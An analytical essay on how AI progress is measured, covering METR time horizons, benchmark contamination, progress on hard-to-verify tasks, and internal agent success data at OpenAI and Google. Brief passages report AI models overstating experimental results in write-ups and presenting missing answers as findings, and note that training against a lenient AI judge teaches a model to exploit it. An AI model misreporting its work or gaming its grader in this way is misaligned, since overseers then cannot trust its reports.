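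METR thinks the new tasks cover a slightly different range of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. A real increase in the doubling time from 131 to 165 days would be important, but replacing some of the tasks can produce a difference of the same size.

Even with a fixed set of tasks, task length in minutes is an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 26 AI systems' results on METR's tasks with an item-response model that allowed difficulty to rise faster in some ranges of task length than in others. They found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes. Their model predicted held-out results better than a straight-line model on all 12 measures of accuracy. Its estimates differed most from METR's for six systems whose horizons METR had put between two and 15 minutes, and some of those estimates fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

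A system whose horizon grows from four to 15 minutes has made almost two doublings on METR's chart, but according to the reanalysis, its chances of success improve only slightly on tasks of any length. If systems improved steadily, their horizons would therefore rise quickly through this range and then appear to slow down at longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially overall, and their estimates for the strongest systems nearly match METR's. They also found that the abilities in their model, once rescaled, almost exactly reproduced METR's original horizons. METR's chart may therefore reflect general ability on its tasks more accurately than the length of task a system can manage.

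Nobody knows how difficulty rises with length on tasks much longer than METR's current ones, which take people up to about 30 hours. If difficulty rises steeply there, horizons will grow slowly and steady progress will look like a slowdown. If it flattens, horizons will grow quickly. Cotra gives a reason to expect some flattening. Most projects that take a person months can be divided into pieces that take days or weeks, much as a 100-question arithmetic test is a hundred half-minute tasks. If AI agents could divide the work well enough, one that could reliably do two weeks of it might make progress on projects of almost any size. She doubts this will work completely, because someone still has to understand how the pieces fit together.

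METR is also running out of tasks that are hard enough for the newest models. By Cotra's count, the set had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 of them at least once. That is why the confidence interval for the model's horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, or about 3.6 doublings. At the doubling time of 3.6 months reported by Kinniment and colleagues, that interval covers about 13 months of progress, so a single new result could neither reveal nor rule out a pause of several months.

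### Steadier rates, shakier levels

When the tasks stay the same, estimates of the doubling time are more robust than estimates of the horizons. METR normally treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it comes from a few successful attempts or from an estimate. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler added this uncertainty to the calculation. This widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time hardly changed.

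If every human time is half what it should be, so is every horizon. Correcting this turns a rise from one hour to eight into a rise from two hours to 16, which is still three doublings over the same period. The doubling time changes only if the error is proportionally larger for some tasks than for others.

ErnestScribbler identifies one such possible error that he could not test. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger engineers. Suppose the people who timed the eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who timed the eight-minute ones. The slower engineers would need 16 hours for the long tasks, so progress from eight minutes to eight hours would really be 6.9 doublings instead of 5.9. The true doubling time would be about 14% shorter than the measured one, and progress would be faster than it looks.

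Mistakes in the analysis can also affect new models more than old ones. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that its results have become more sensitive to modelling choices as its tasks have become saturated. METR corrected a mistake in how it kept its fitted curves from taking extreme shapes, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or roughly five weeks of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. If METR had made the correction partway through a series of results without recalculating the earlier ones, the trend would have seemed to dip.

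The exponential trend also appears with curves other than the logistic and tasks other than METR's. A commenter on shash42's *How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that many other curves fit the results and also give exponential growth. *WeirdML Time Horizons* calculated a doubling time of about five months from a different set of machine learning problems. It used language models to estimate how long people would need, and their estimates were far too high on the three tasks that the author checked. The horizons are therefore unreliable, but the trend can still hold if the overestimates are similar across tasks.

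METR's data support the claim that time horizons have grown very quickly since 2019, but they can't establish whether growth has recently begun to speed up or level off. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth models to METR's results. All four fitted about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but very different forecasts.

### The same ranking with a different rate

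Zhu's price study gives a measured example of how a rate can change while the ranking stays the same. He wanted to know how quickly AI was getting cheaper after adjusting for quality. The average listed price of the models on sale rose slightly between January 2025 and July 2026, but the models became much more capable, so the price of a given level of capability fell. To calculate by how much, he built a capability scale by fitting an item-response model to 4,605 benchmark scores for 782 AI models.

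The scale depends on ten older benchmarks that link early models to recent ones. Zhu rebuilt the scale without the six that showed signs of contamination. The ranking of models barely changed (correlation 0.998), but the estimated fall in prices was smaller under all three methods of handling uncertainty in the capability estimates.

| Treatment of uncertainty in capability | Yearly price fall, all ten linking benchmarks | Yearly price fall, six suspect benchmarks removed |
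|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 59% | 32% |
| Pull uncertain estimates towards the average | 53% | 30% |
| Use many random draws from the plausible range | 40% | 29% |

On a logarithmic scale, removing the six benchmarks cut the rate by more than half under the first two treatments. Under the third, which Zhu had chosen before he began, the change was small enough to be due to chance. He does not know which treatment is correct. The six benchmarks may not be contaminated, but the result shows how much the rate depends on them.

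The apparent rate of progress can change while the ranking of models stays the same, because a ranking doesn't include the distances between them. Three models released a year apart might have capabilities of 0, 1 and 2 on one scale and 0, 1.6 and 2 on another. The order is the same, but the first scale shows steady progress and the second shows a sharp slowdown. In Zhu's case, the new spacing weakened the link between capability and price. On the old scale, a model one standard deviation more capable than another cost much more, but on the new scale the price difference was only about half as large.

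The timing of releases also affected the measured rate. Half of the price fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. Under Zhu's chosen method, the index did not fall between January and July 2026. Starting the calculation one month later, after the February drop, would have reduced the yearly fall from 40% to 35%. Any measure that moves mainly when companies release new models will have flat stretches that are easy to mistake for a stall.

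The rate of price decline fell by half in this study, but the growth in capability hardly changed. With all ten linking benchmarks and no allowance for uncertainty, the average capability of the models on sale rose by 1.48 standard deviations over the period, and without the suspect six it rose by 1.55. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found similar agreement between two indexes built from different sets of benchmarks. The best models improved by 1.16 standard deviations a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index and by 1.24 on the other index.

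These results make it less likely that the measured growth in capability comes from a few bad benchmarks. But a standard deviation here is the spread among the models themselves, so dividing by it would hide a flaw in the benchmarks that stretched the distances between all the models by the same factor. Two indices can also agree because developers have trained their models for both sets of tests. Witkin raises this objection to the agreement among time horizons.

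## Is progress slower on messy work that is hard to check?

Even with perfect tests, AI systems could improve more slowly at work that only a person can judge, because reinforcement learning gives them far more practice at tasks that a program can score. Some critics therefore expect fast progress in programming and mathematics but slow progress in judgment, taste and planning.

### How a check becomes a skill

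Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at programming tasks during training, and 100 of the results are good. A perfect set of automatic tests rewards exactly those 100, and training makes the behaviour that produced them more likely.

Suppose the task is to write a strategy memo, and the check is a judge who is right 80% of the time about good and bad memos alike. If 100 of 1,000 memos are good, the judge rewards 80 of them but also 180 of the 900 bad ones, so fewer than a third of the rewarded memos are good. Training still favors good memos, because each is four times as likely to be rewarded as a bad one, but it needs more attempts than it would with a perfect judge. The problem shrinks as the model improves. Once 500 of 1,000 memos are good, the same judge rewards 400 good ones and 100 bad ones.

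Random mistakes by the judge therefore slow learning most when a model is still bad at the task. A consistent bias is worse, because more training does not remove it. If the judge scores confident memos above accurate ones, the model learns to sound confident. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge on freelance projects and found it too generous. A model trained to satisfy that judge would partly learn to exploit its mistakes.

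Some checks also cost more and take longer than others. If an expert charges $100 an hour and needs half an hour to assess a memo, scoring 100,000 attempts costs $5 million and takes 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. A developer can hire many experts at once, but that doesn't help when the check depends on waiting to see how a decision turns out, such as the choice of a research direction. By the time the outcome is clear, hundreds of other decisions will have affected the result.

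Judging an argument is hard to train because experts are expensive and disagree with each other. Taste in research is slow to train because the experiments have to run first. Planning a long project has both problems, and it is also hard to tell from a single result at the end which steps were wise.

This would matter little if skills learned on checkable tasks carried over to other work. A model that learns to look for errors in its code might also look for errors in a memo. The argument for slow progress therefore requires both that hard-to-check work gets less useful training and that training on other tasks does not make up for it. The costs alone make the first premise plausible, but the second needs evidence.

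Epoch AI raised the possibility of a weaker version of the claim, that progress hasn't slowed on any kind of work but has sped up more on checkable work than on the rest. Suppose the time horizon on checkable tasks is 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, while the horizon on messy tasks is five hours and still doubles every seven months, the pace METR measured for software up to early 2025.

| | Checkable tasks | Messy tasks | Time for messy tasks to reach the checkable level of that date |
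|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 40 hours | 5 hours | 21 months |
| A year later | about 400 hours | about 16 hours | 32 months |

Messy work would be improving more than threefold a year, as fast as software once did, but its delay would still grow by 11 months in a year. The stall account would be right that harder capabilities were improving much more slowly than benchmark scores, but wrong that AI progress was slowing.

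### What METR found in 2025

The original version of METR's first time-horizon study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), scored its longer tasks for "messiness" by counting how many of 16 features each one had. These included irreversible mistakes, an environment that changes while the agent works, and a need to seek out information missing from the instructions. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but their success rates rose at a similar pace on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks.

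The lag account predicts this result, but the tasks covered only the lower part of the messiness scale. They averaged about three of the 16 features and none had more than eight, whereas METR estimated that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Most were also scored automatically. The study therefore found that AI performance was improving about as fast on slightly messy software tasks as on clean ones, which is weak evidence about tasks with no clear goal or scoring rule.

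METR then compared time horizons across subjects, using existing benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, science questions, computer use and self-driving cars. It described the trends as similar and exponential, but at different levels. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but grew at a similar rate. That gap is between five and seven doublings, so if a doubling takes four months, computer use was about two years behind.

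METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. With exponential growth, a field that is far behind can still reach the leading field's current level quickly. If its horizons are a thousand times shorter, it needs ten doublings, which would take three years, but only if its horizons also double every 3.6 months.

Self-driving was an exception. METR estimated that the distance Tesla's system could drive without trouble was doubling only about every 20 months. The comparison is rough, because that system is very different from a language model and the data came from drivers' own reports. Still, it shows that progress isn't guaranteed to be as fast in a field where much of the learning has to happen on real roads.

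METR's comparison across subjects also leaves out most hard-to-check work. Mathematics problems have answer keys, and a program can inspect a computer's files to see whether an agent completed a task. The tests covered new subjects but were still easy to score. The results are evidence against the idea that AI is improving only at programming, but they don't show whether it is improving as fast at work that requires judgment.

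### Judgment tasks in METR's November 2026 update

METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, addressed this gap. According to Newsroom America's summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, the update added tasks that METR estimated would take people far longer than the original ones, some tasks that were more open-ended, and tasks that require the kind of judgment involved in AI research.

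METR found no slowdown on the main trend. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information's report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can complete, called their horizon, doubled about every 3.6 months. These figures fit METR's earlier results. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours, and three doublings at that rate would bring it to 40 hours in just under 11 months. The agreement is only approximate because the two horizons come from different sets of tasks.

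Models did worse on the judgment tasks. In one, which is close to METR's own work, they designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. A good evaluation has to measure something worth knowing, and no program can check that.

Press reports differ on how good the best designs were. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of them useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both could be true if the bar is lower than real usefulness, for example if METR used it to mark designs that were competent but not worth running. Faisal writes that "no model cleared the bar", which conflicts with the "borderline above" rating unless a borderline result does not count as clearing it.

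The disagreement is more about the level of performance than its direction. If METR counted only useful designs, it would find none in either year, and progress would seem to have stalled. The graded ratings show an improvement that this count would miss, much as the merge rate didn't show the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. But we can't calculate a rate of progress from two verbal ratings, because the labels don't measure how large the step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is. So we can't compare that step with three doublings of a time horizon.

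In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. METR (2026) had already used a similar test in September, as one of five tasks in its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. That test, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), compares a model's ratings of arguments with those of experts.

Newsroom America also reports that Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of Princeton's reliability study, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. It reports that Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. To measure such a trend, human raters need to apply the same standard for years. If METR's researchers expect more from an evaluation design in 2026 than in 2025 because they have seen better ones, their ratings will understate the improvement.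 Their ratings may instead overstate it if they have grown used to the style of AI models.

### Worse, or slower to improve?

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) disputes the argument for slow progress in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*. He argues that people confuse being worse at something with not improving quickly at it. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify, and when he looked for such tasks where it was not improving rapidly, he found hardly any.

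| Kind of work | Todd's evidence of progress | How testers score it |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual reasoning | Steady gains on LMCA over three years, reaching parity with experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend continues | Comparison with experts' ratings |
| Research taste | Gains on an experiment-design benchmark, faster since about the start of 2026 | Performance reached for a given amount of computing |
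| Legal work | From no completed tasks in March 2026 to about 16% in November | Completion of realistic legal tasks |
| Creative writing | Steady gains by the best models, with one brief setback | Readers' choices between two texts |

The tests cover very different kinds of work and all show gains, which is good evidence against the claim that AI has stopped improving outside programming and mathematics. But each test required a way to score the work, and the scoring often leaves out the part that is hardest to check.

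LMCA is the best example. It contains more than a thousand arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety, which the nonprofit Redwood Research had experts rate. Collecting the ratings was expensive, but a program can now compare a new model's ratings with them in seconds. A developer could train a model on similar data. The test also measures how well a model recognises good arguments, which may be easier than producing them. Todd reports similar progress on a second Redwood test that is closer to ordinary research. In that test, models comment on draft notes about AI alignment and people grade the comments.

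The research benchmark leaves out a different part of the job, choosing the problem. Todd quotes a definition of research taste as the ability to choose interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. In the benchmark, a model designs experiments to improve a given outcome, such as how well another model performs after extra training on a particular task. A model with better taste reaches the same performance with less computing power. The benchmark therefore tests how well a model designs experiments and, to some extent, how well it interprets the results.

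When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. But on a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Todd's benchmark would not have exposed the poor choice of measures, because it specifies what to optimise.

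The legal figures come from a benchmark by the legal AI company Harvey. A rise from zero to 16% in eight months would be fast, but the two scores Todd links to are on separate leaderboards, and only the March one is labelled as version 1. If the tasks or scoring rules changed, part of the rise may not come from better models. Even if the test stayed the same, GPT-5.4 could have been close to completing many of the tasks in March, so that a modest improvement would have been enough to produce the rise.

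Most of Todd's other evidence is about how much people use AI. He reports that spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026, and that about 20% of books are now more than a quarter AI-generated and bring in about 10% of revenue. The hedge fund manager Ken Griffin called AI's output mostly "garbage" in January, but four months later he said that AI agents were doing work in hours or days that would take people with advanced finance degrees weeks or months. Clients do not usually keep paying for useless work, but spending also rises when products become cheaper or better known, and books that sell can still be worse than what a skilled author would write.

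The evidence on creative writing has a similar weakness. Todd cites a New York Times quiz in which readers preferred AI text to passages by famous authors more than half the time. Choosing between two passages is quick and easy, so developers can use such comparisons in training. It is much harder to test whether a 400-page novel is coherent, and success with short passages does not show that AI can write one.

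Todd is more cautious about the rate of progress than his title suggests. He allows that AI might be improving more slowly than average at research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing, though probably still fast. These are close to the skills critics have in mind, so his evidence is consistent with the weaker version of their claim, that AI keeps improving at messy work but the gap between this and the most easily checked work grows.

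Todd gives two reasons to expect continued progress. The first is that verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on harder-to-check tasks but take longer. If each round of feedback takes longer, progress should be slower unless developers spend more to compensate. This supports a lower rate of progress as well as a later start. The second reason is that AI generalises from more verifiable tasks to less verifiable ones. This could keep the rates of progress on both kinds of task similar, and Todd's argument for a delay of only a couple of years depends heavily on it.

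### How far can the trends be extended?

Todd's date for conceptual reasoning extends a trend of about three years by another 13 to 18 months. That is fairly short, but a few years of data can be consistent with very different futures. Suppose experts would score 80 on some test and two models start at 20. One gains 15 points a year, and the other closes a third of its remaining gap with experts each year. After three years they score 65 and about 62, but a year later the first matches the experts while the second is at about 68.

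| Year | Gaining 15 points a year | Closing a third of the gap each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 35 | 40 |
| 2 | 50 | 53 |
| 3 | 65 | 62 |
| 4 | 80 | 68 |

The two columns differ by at most five points in the first three years, a gap that noise in a real benchmark could hide. But one model family reaches expert level in year 4, while the other keeps getting closer and never reaches it.

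LMCA can show that a model is approaching expert judgment but not that it has surpassed it, because the benchmark treats the experts' ratings as the correct answers. A model that understood an argument better than the experts would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. Todd expects four more years of existing trends to produce superhuman AI at many tasks that are hard to verify, and LMCA could not confirm that even if it happened.

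At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, four years contains more than 13 doublings, which would take a horizon of 40 hours to about 400,000 hours, or 200 years of full-time work. No one has a test with tasks anywhere near that long. The trend could continue, but METR's data cover only a small part of that range. If the horizon on messy work is now ten doublings behind the horizon on software, it would reach today's software level in three years at the same rate, but would need almost six years if each doubling took seven months.

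Todd thinks progress could also be much faster. If AI systems discovered more efficient ways to learn, they would need less feedback, and progress on hard-to-check work would lag much less. He thinks the search for such methods is probably itself a verifiable task, so the breakthrough could take as little as a year.

### Can AI invent the methods it needs?

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested something very close to this by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 40 to 60, the models' methods would have raised it to 43 and 40.4.

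The result fits poorly with both a simple version of the verifiability argument and Todd's fastest scenario. The models could measure whether a training method worked, but they did not come close to the human result. One possible reason is that each check was expensive. A model can make thousands of attempts at a small programming problem, but even a budget of thousands of dollars pays for only a limited number of training experiments. Choosing which ideas to try then matters much more, and that requires taste, which is hard to train.

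The models' write-ups also overstated their results. In Epoch's office test, GPT-6 Astra similarly presented missing answers as a finding. In both cases, the model had measurements but drew the wrong conclusion from them. A program that checks only an experiment's final score does little to reward an accurate write-up.

Epoch's test does not measure how fast models are improving. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. Their training data already included information about the human method, so some or all of the difference may have come from memory. To compare models across time, Epoch would need a new method of similar difficulty that was in none of the models' training data, and that test would work only until the method entered the training data of later models.

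*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two research questions whose answers had not yet been published, so the agents could not rely on memory. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. This matches the division between coding and experimental judgment that Mantell and Stewart described at Epoch.

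Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate. An agent that satisfied the authors half the time would fail both one time in four. The authors had also answered the questions themselves, so they may have been unusually alert to anything the agents missed. But they were well placed to judge the work, and their judgment is more direct evidence about open-ended research than a score against an answer key.

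This uncertainty remains with the newest models. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1, but limited that conclusion to verifiable tasks. There was again no comparable measurement for work that is hard to check. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on one test, a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly. It was uncertain about full automation of AI research but thought it unlikely.

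### Does AI have to learn on the job?

Better training methods would still need something to learn from. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and another co-author of the reliability study, thinks this puts a limit on the speed of progress. He set out the argument in April 2025 in a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, published as *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*

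Narayanan argues that a travel-booking agent, like a self-driving car, has to encounter real failures before it can learn to handle them. Much of that learning has to happen on real tasks inside organisations. Even with faster computers, collecting the data would take time, and people might not want to suffer the early mistakes.

The consequences of errors matter, as does the difficulty of collecting data. Narayanan found AI research tools that write reports more useful than agents that shop on the web. A reader can ignore a bad paragraph, but by the time a user notices a wrong purchase, the money has been spent. This also limits training, because a developer can't let a model practice with customers' money the way it can practice by writing a million bad reports.

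Cotra accepts that real-world data is slow to collect but doubts that models will need so much of it. She suggests that ten million practice runs on video games might reduce the real-world examples needed to become a lawyer or an engineer from ten million to 10,000. Her numbers are only illustrative, but with enough transfer from practice to real work, the delay from collecting data would hardly be noticeable. If 100 firms each supplied one example a day, collecting ten million would take about 274 years, while collecting 10,000 would take 100 days.

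She also questions whether reliability has to come from long experience with each job. She thinks models lack a few general abilities, especially noticing and correcting their own errors and learning from little data. If those abilities reached human level, a model could become reliable in many jobs without much practice at each. Performance on messy work might then improve suddenly after years of lagging, which could not be predicted from a steady trend line.

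Narayanan replied that he expected the gap between capability and reliability to take a long time to close, but did not think this was logically necessary. He had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone could make AI reliable. He also thought that the new reasoning models were making AI more uneven, because they were good only in areas with clear answers. Cotra thought AI was still uneven but was not sure the unevenness was increasing.

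They agreed on the kind of evidence that would help. Narayanan said he would be persuaded by significant transfer from games to open-ended tasks, or by a system that learned a real-world skill, such as planning a wedding, almost entirely in a laboratory. A reliable enough agent would count against his view even if it checked everything three times and was therefore too slow and expensive to sell.

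The results since then do not settle the argument. Software has advanced faster than even Cotra forecast in January 2026, but it is the field where feedback is easiest to get. The gains on LMCA could come from transfer, as she would expect, or from developers paying experts to produce similar ratings for training. If transfer explains the gains, models should also be improving at kinds of judgment that nobody has tested or trained for, whereas training on expert ratings may limit progress to the skills that someone has paid to measure. Cotra pointed out that researchers cannot test for transfer without knowing what a model was trained on, and that companies do not tell them.

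## Is the gap widening inside AI companies?

OpenAI and Google have begun to publish data on how their own researchers use AI agents. This data is closer to real work than any benchmark, because someone at the company wanted each result. The writer Ramez Naam uses it to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

### How OpenAI grades its agents

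In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how the company measures success on work that its researchers hand to coding agents. An AI agent grades the work by looking for evidence of whether each task succeeded. OpenAI groups the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need. METR, by contrast, pays people to attempt many of its tasks and times them.

From January to July, success rates generally rose across several groups. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and its trend chart omits points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who maintain its computer systems.

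OpenAI published its second *Research acceleration* post (2026) in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the post's figures for tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. One news report, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), took the 46% overall success rate as a sign that AI development could speed up, while another, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), emphasised the 75% failure rate on inference code. Of these results, only the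 change from March to October is evidence about the rate of progress.

Leaving out unclear outcomes could bias the results in either direction. If 600 of 1,000 tasks had a clear outcome and agents succeeded at 276 of those, the published rate would be 46%. The true rate could be anywhere from 28%, if agents failed every unclear task, to 68%, if they succeeded at all of them. The tasks OpenAI dropped were probably also harder to check than the ones it kept, so the records may leave out some of the messiest work.

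In the six months before the September post, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. If that were still true in October, when agents completed 35% of such tasks alone, the success rate including tasks with human help would be over 70%. An intervention could be a one-line correction or an hour of debugging, so that rate doesn't show how much work the agents saved.

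The safety report for Google's newest model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research while people remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI writes most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The remaining 12% can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, because a code change can take a person two minutes or two days.

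### Naam's comparison

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the two companies' internal 80% time horizons with horizons based on benchmarks. He estimates the benchmark-based horizons by converting a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to a METR time horizon. He also includes the horizons in AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research.

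His estimate for the best model on 1 September is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons must therefore be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The hours behind his other ratios can be calculated the same way.

| Source of the 80% horizon | Approximate length | Ratio to OpenAI's | Ratio to Google's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index scores of matched models | 6–7 hours | 33 | 41 |
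| AI 2027 scenario | 17–22 hours | 111 | 114 |
| Index score of the best model on 1 September | 26.7 hours | 133 | 177 |

The matched ratios are the fairest because they compare the same models on benchmarks and at work. Matching lowers OpenAI's ratio from 133 to 33, so comparing different models had made the ratio about four times as large.

Naam attributes the gap to benchmark designers relying on clear-cut tasks that a program can score, while real work is messier, even in computer science. That would explain why there is a gap, but not necessarily why it would widen. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, work inside OpenAI would be 18 months behind the benchmarks. The lag account is consistent with that delay as long as the delay is not growing.

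We can check the size of the gap without the Epoch index. Suppose the 40-hour tasks that The Information reported for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra represent a 50% horizon. If success falls with task length as it did for GPT-5, the 80% horizon would be about seven hours, close to Naam's figure for matched models. Both numbers depend on extrapolating beyond the task lengths METR can measure reliably.

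OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, so their 50% horizon was probably a little over two hours. If they were about as capable as GPT-6 Astra, their horizon on benchmarks would be about 18 times as long. This comparison requires almost no extrapolation from OpenAI's data, and it shows that Naam's choice of an 80% standard isn't the only cause of the gap.

### Three objections

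In an addendum, Naam considers three objections: the Epoch index may be a poor measure for this purpose, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some tasks may be impossible.

The objection to the index is reasonable, because converting index scores to hours assumes that the past relationship between the index and METR's horizons still holds for the strongest models. If the conversion is off by two doublings, the ratio would be about 8 or 132 instead of 33. But the objection doesn't apply to the comparison at 50% success, which doesn't use the index and also shows a large gap.

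If Anthropic is far ahead, that could explain why the best model on benchmarks did so much better than the agents at OpenAI and Google, but not the matched ratios, which compare each company's agents with benchmark estimates for the same models. Real work could still be going better at Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code* reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the company's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. That is a gain of 2.2 in log-odds, twice the gain on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months. But without task lengths, the figure can't be converted into a horizon, and the two companies may define success differently. Naam criticises Anthropic for not releasing data as detailed as OpenAI's.

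Impossible tasks are the most serious of the three problems. A researcher may ask an agent to make a wrong idea work or to use a file that no longer exists. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, but a company's records will contain them. The table shows their effect on an 80% horizon. The calculation uses the slope of GPT-5's success curve on METR's tasks, 0.56 log-odds per doubling of task length.

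| Share of tasks that are impossible | Success needed on the others to reach 80% overall | Effect on the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | None |
| 10% | 89% | 2.4 times shorter |
| 15% | 94% | 5.6 times shorter |
| 20% | 100% | No horizon, because 80% is out of reach |

If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible and none of METR's were, the ratio of 33 at 80% success would fall to about six. At 50% success, the same 15% would shorten the horizon only 1.6-fold, reducing the ratio from 18 to about 12. Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the gap at 80% success, but not most of the gap at 50%.

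The human times may not be comparable either. An OpenAI researcher who knows the company's code might need 15 minutes for a repair that takes an outside engineer an hour. If OpenAI's estimates describe the insider and METR's timings come from people new to the task, the same repair is two doublings shorter on OpenAI's scale. METR's horizons could also be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, according to ErnestScribbler. The adjusted ratio of 12 could then be as low as five or as high as 27.

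Researchers at OpenAI can also step in as soon as an agent seems to be going the wrong way, whereas METR leaves it alone until it finishes or runs out of resources. Once a researcher steps in, the task no longer counts as an unassisted success, even if the agent would have recovered. Researchers who expect to steer the agent may write shorter instructions too. Both habits lower the measured success rate without making the agents less capable.

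A real gap probably remains after these corrections, but its size is very uncertain, and a factor of 33 is too precise for this kind of data.

### Is the gap growing?

On tasks of two to four hours, the rise from 23% to 46% is a gain of 1.05 in log-odds. At 0.56 log-odds per doubling of task length, that equals about 1.9 doublings. The rise took about seven months, or 3.7 months per doubling, which is close to the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues measured on METR's tasks. Tasks of four to eight hours improved slightly faster, by 1.28 in log-odds, or one doubling every 3.1 months. If this calculation is right, AI performance on work inside OpenAI is improving at the benchmark pace, and the gap is not widening.

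The result depends on the slope, because on a flatter curve the same gain in success corresponds to a larger increase in length. The rise from 23% to 46% would be 2.3 doublings (one every 3.1 months) with a slope of 0.46, or 1.4 doublings (one every 5.1 months) with a steeper slope of 0.77.

The implied horizons change much more if the slope changed between March and October. OpenAI's two groups of tasks are one doubling apart in length, so the difference between their success rates gives a rough estimate of the slope in each month. The estimates are 0.69 for March and 0.46 for October. The next table compares the horizons these slopes imply with those for a constant slope of 0.56, assuming the typical task in the shorter group takes 2.8 hours.

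| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, constant slope | 38 minutes | 139 minutes | 3.7 months |
| 50% horizon, changing slope | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5.0 months |
| 80% horizon, constant slope | 7 minutes | 25 minutes | 3.7 months |
| 80% horizon, changing slope | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same four success rates are therefore consistent with an 80% horizon that is growing as fast as the benchmarks or one that has almost stopped growing. If the slope changed, agents improved quickly at long tasks but became only slightly more dependable on short ones. This is close to Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the AI 2027 scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. His estimate of about 12 minutes is also close to the 16 minutes in the table.

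However, the evidence that the slope changed is weak. If agents had completed 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the slope would have been 0.59 and the 80% horizon 28 minutes. The AI grader could easily be off by three percentage points, which would be enough to change the 80% horizon from nearly flat to doubling about every six months.

Poor estimates of human time can also flatten the curve, as on METR's longest tasks. A constant share of impossible tasks can flatten it too, as agents approach the highest success rate they can reach. If 15% of tasks were impossible, the slopes would be 0.72 in March and 0.52 in October, so impossible tasks explain only a small part of the change.

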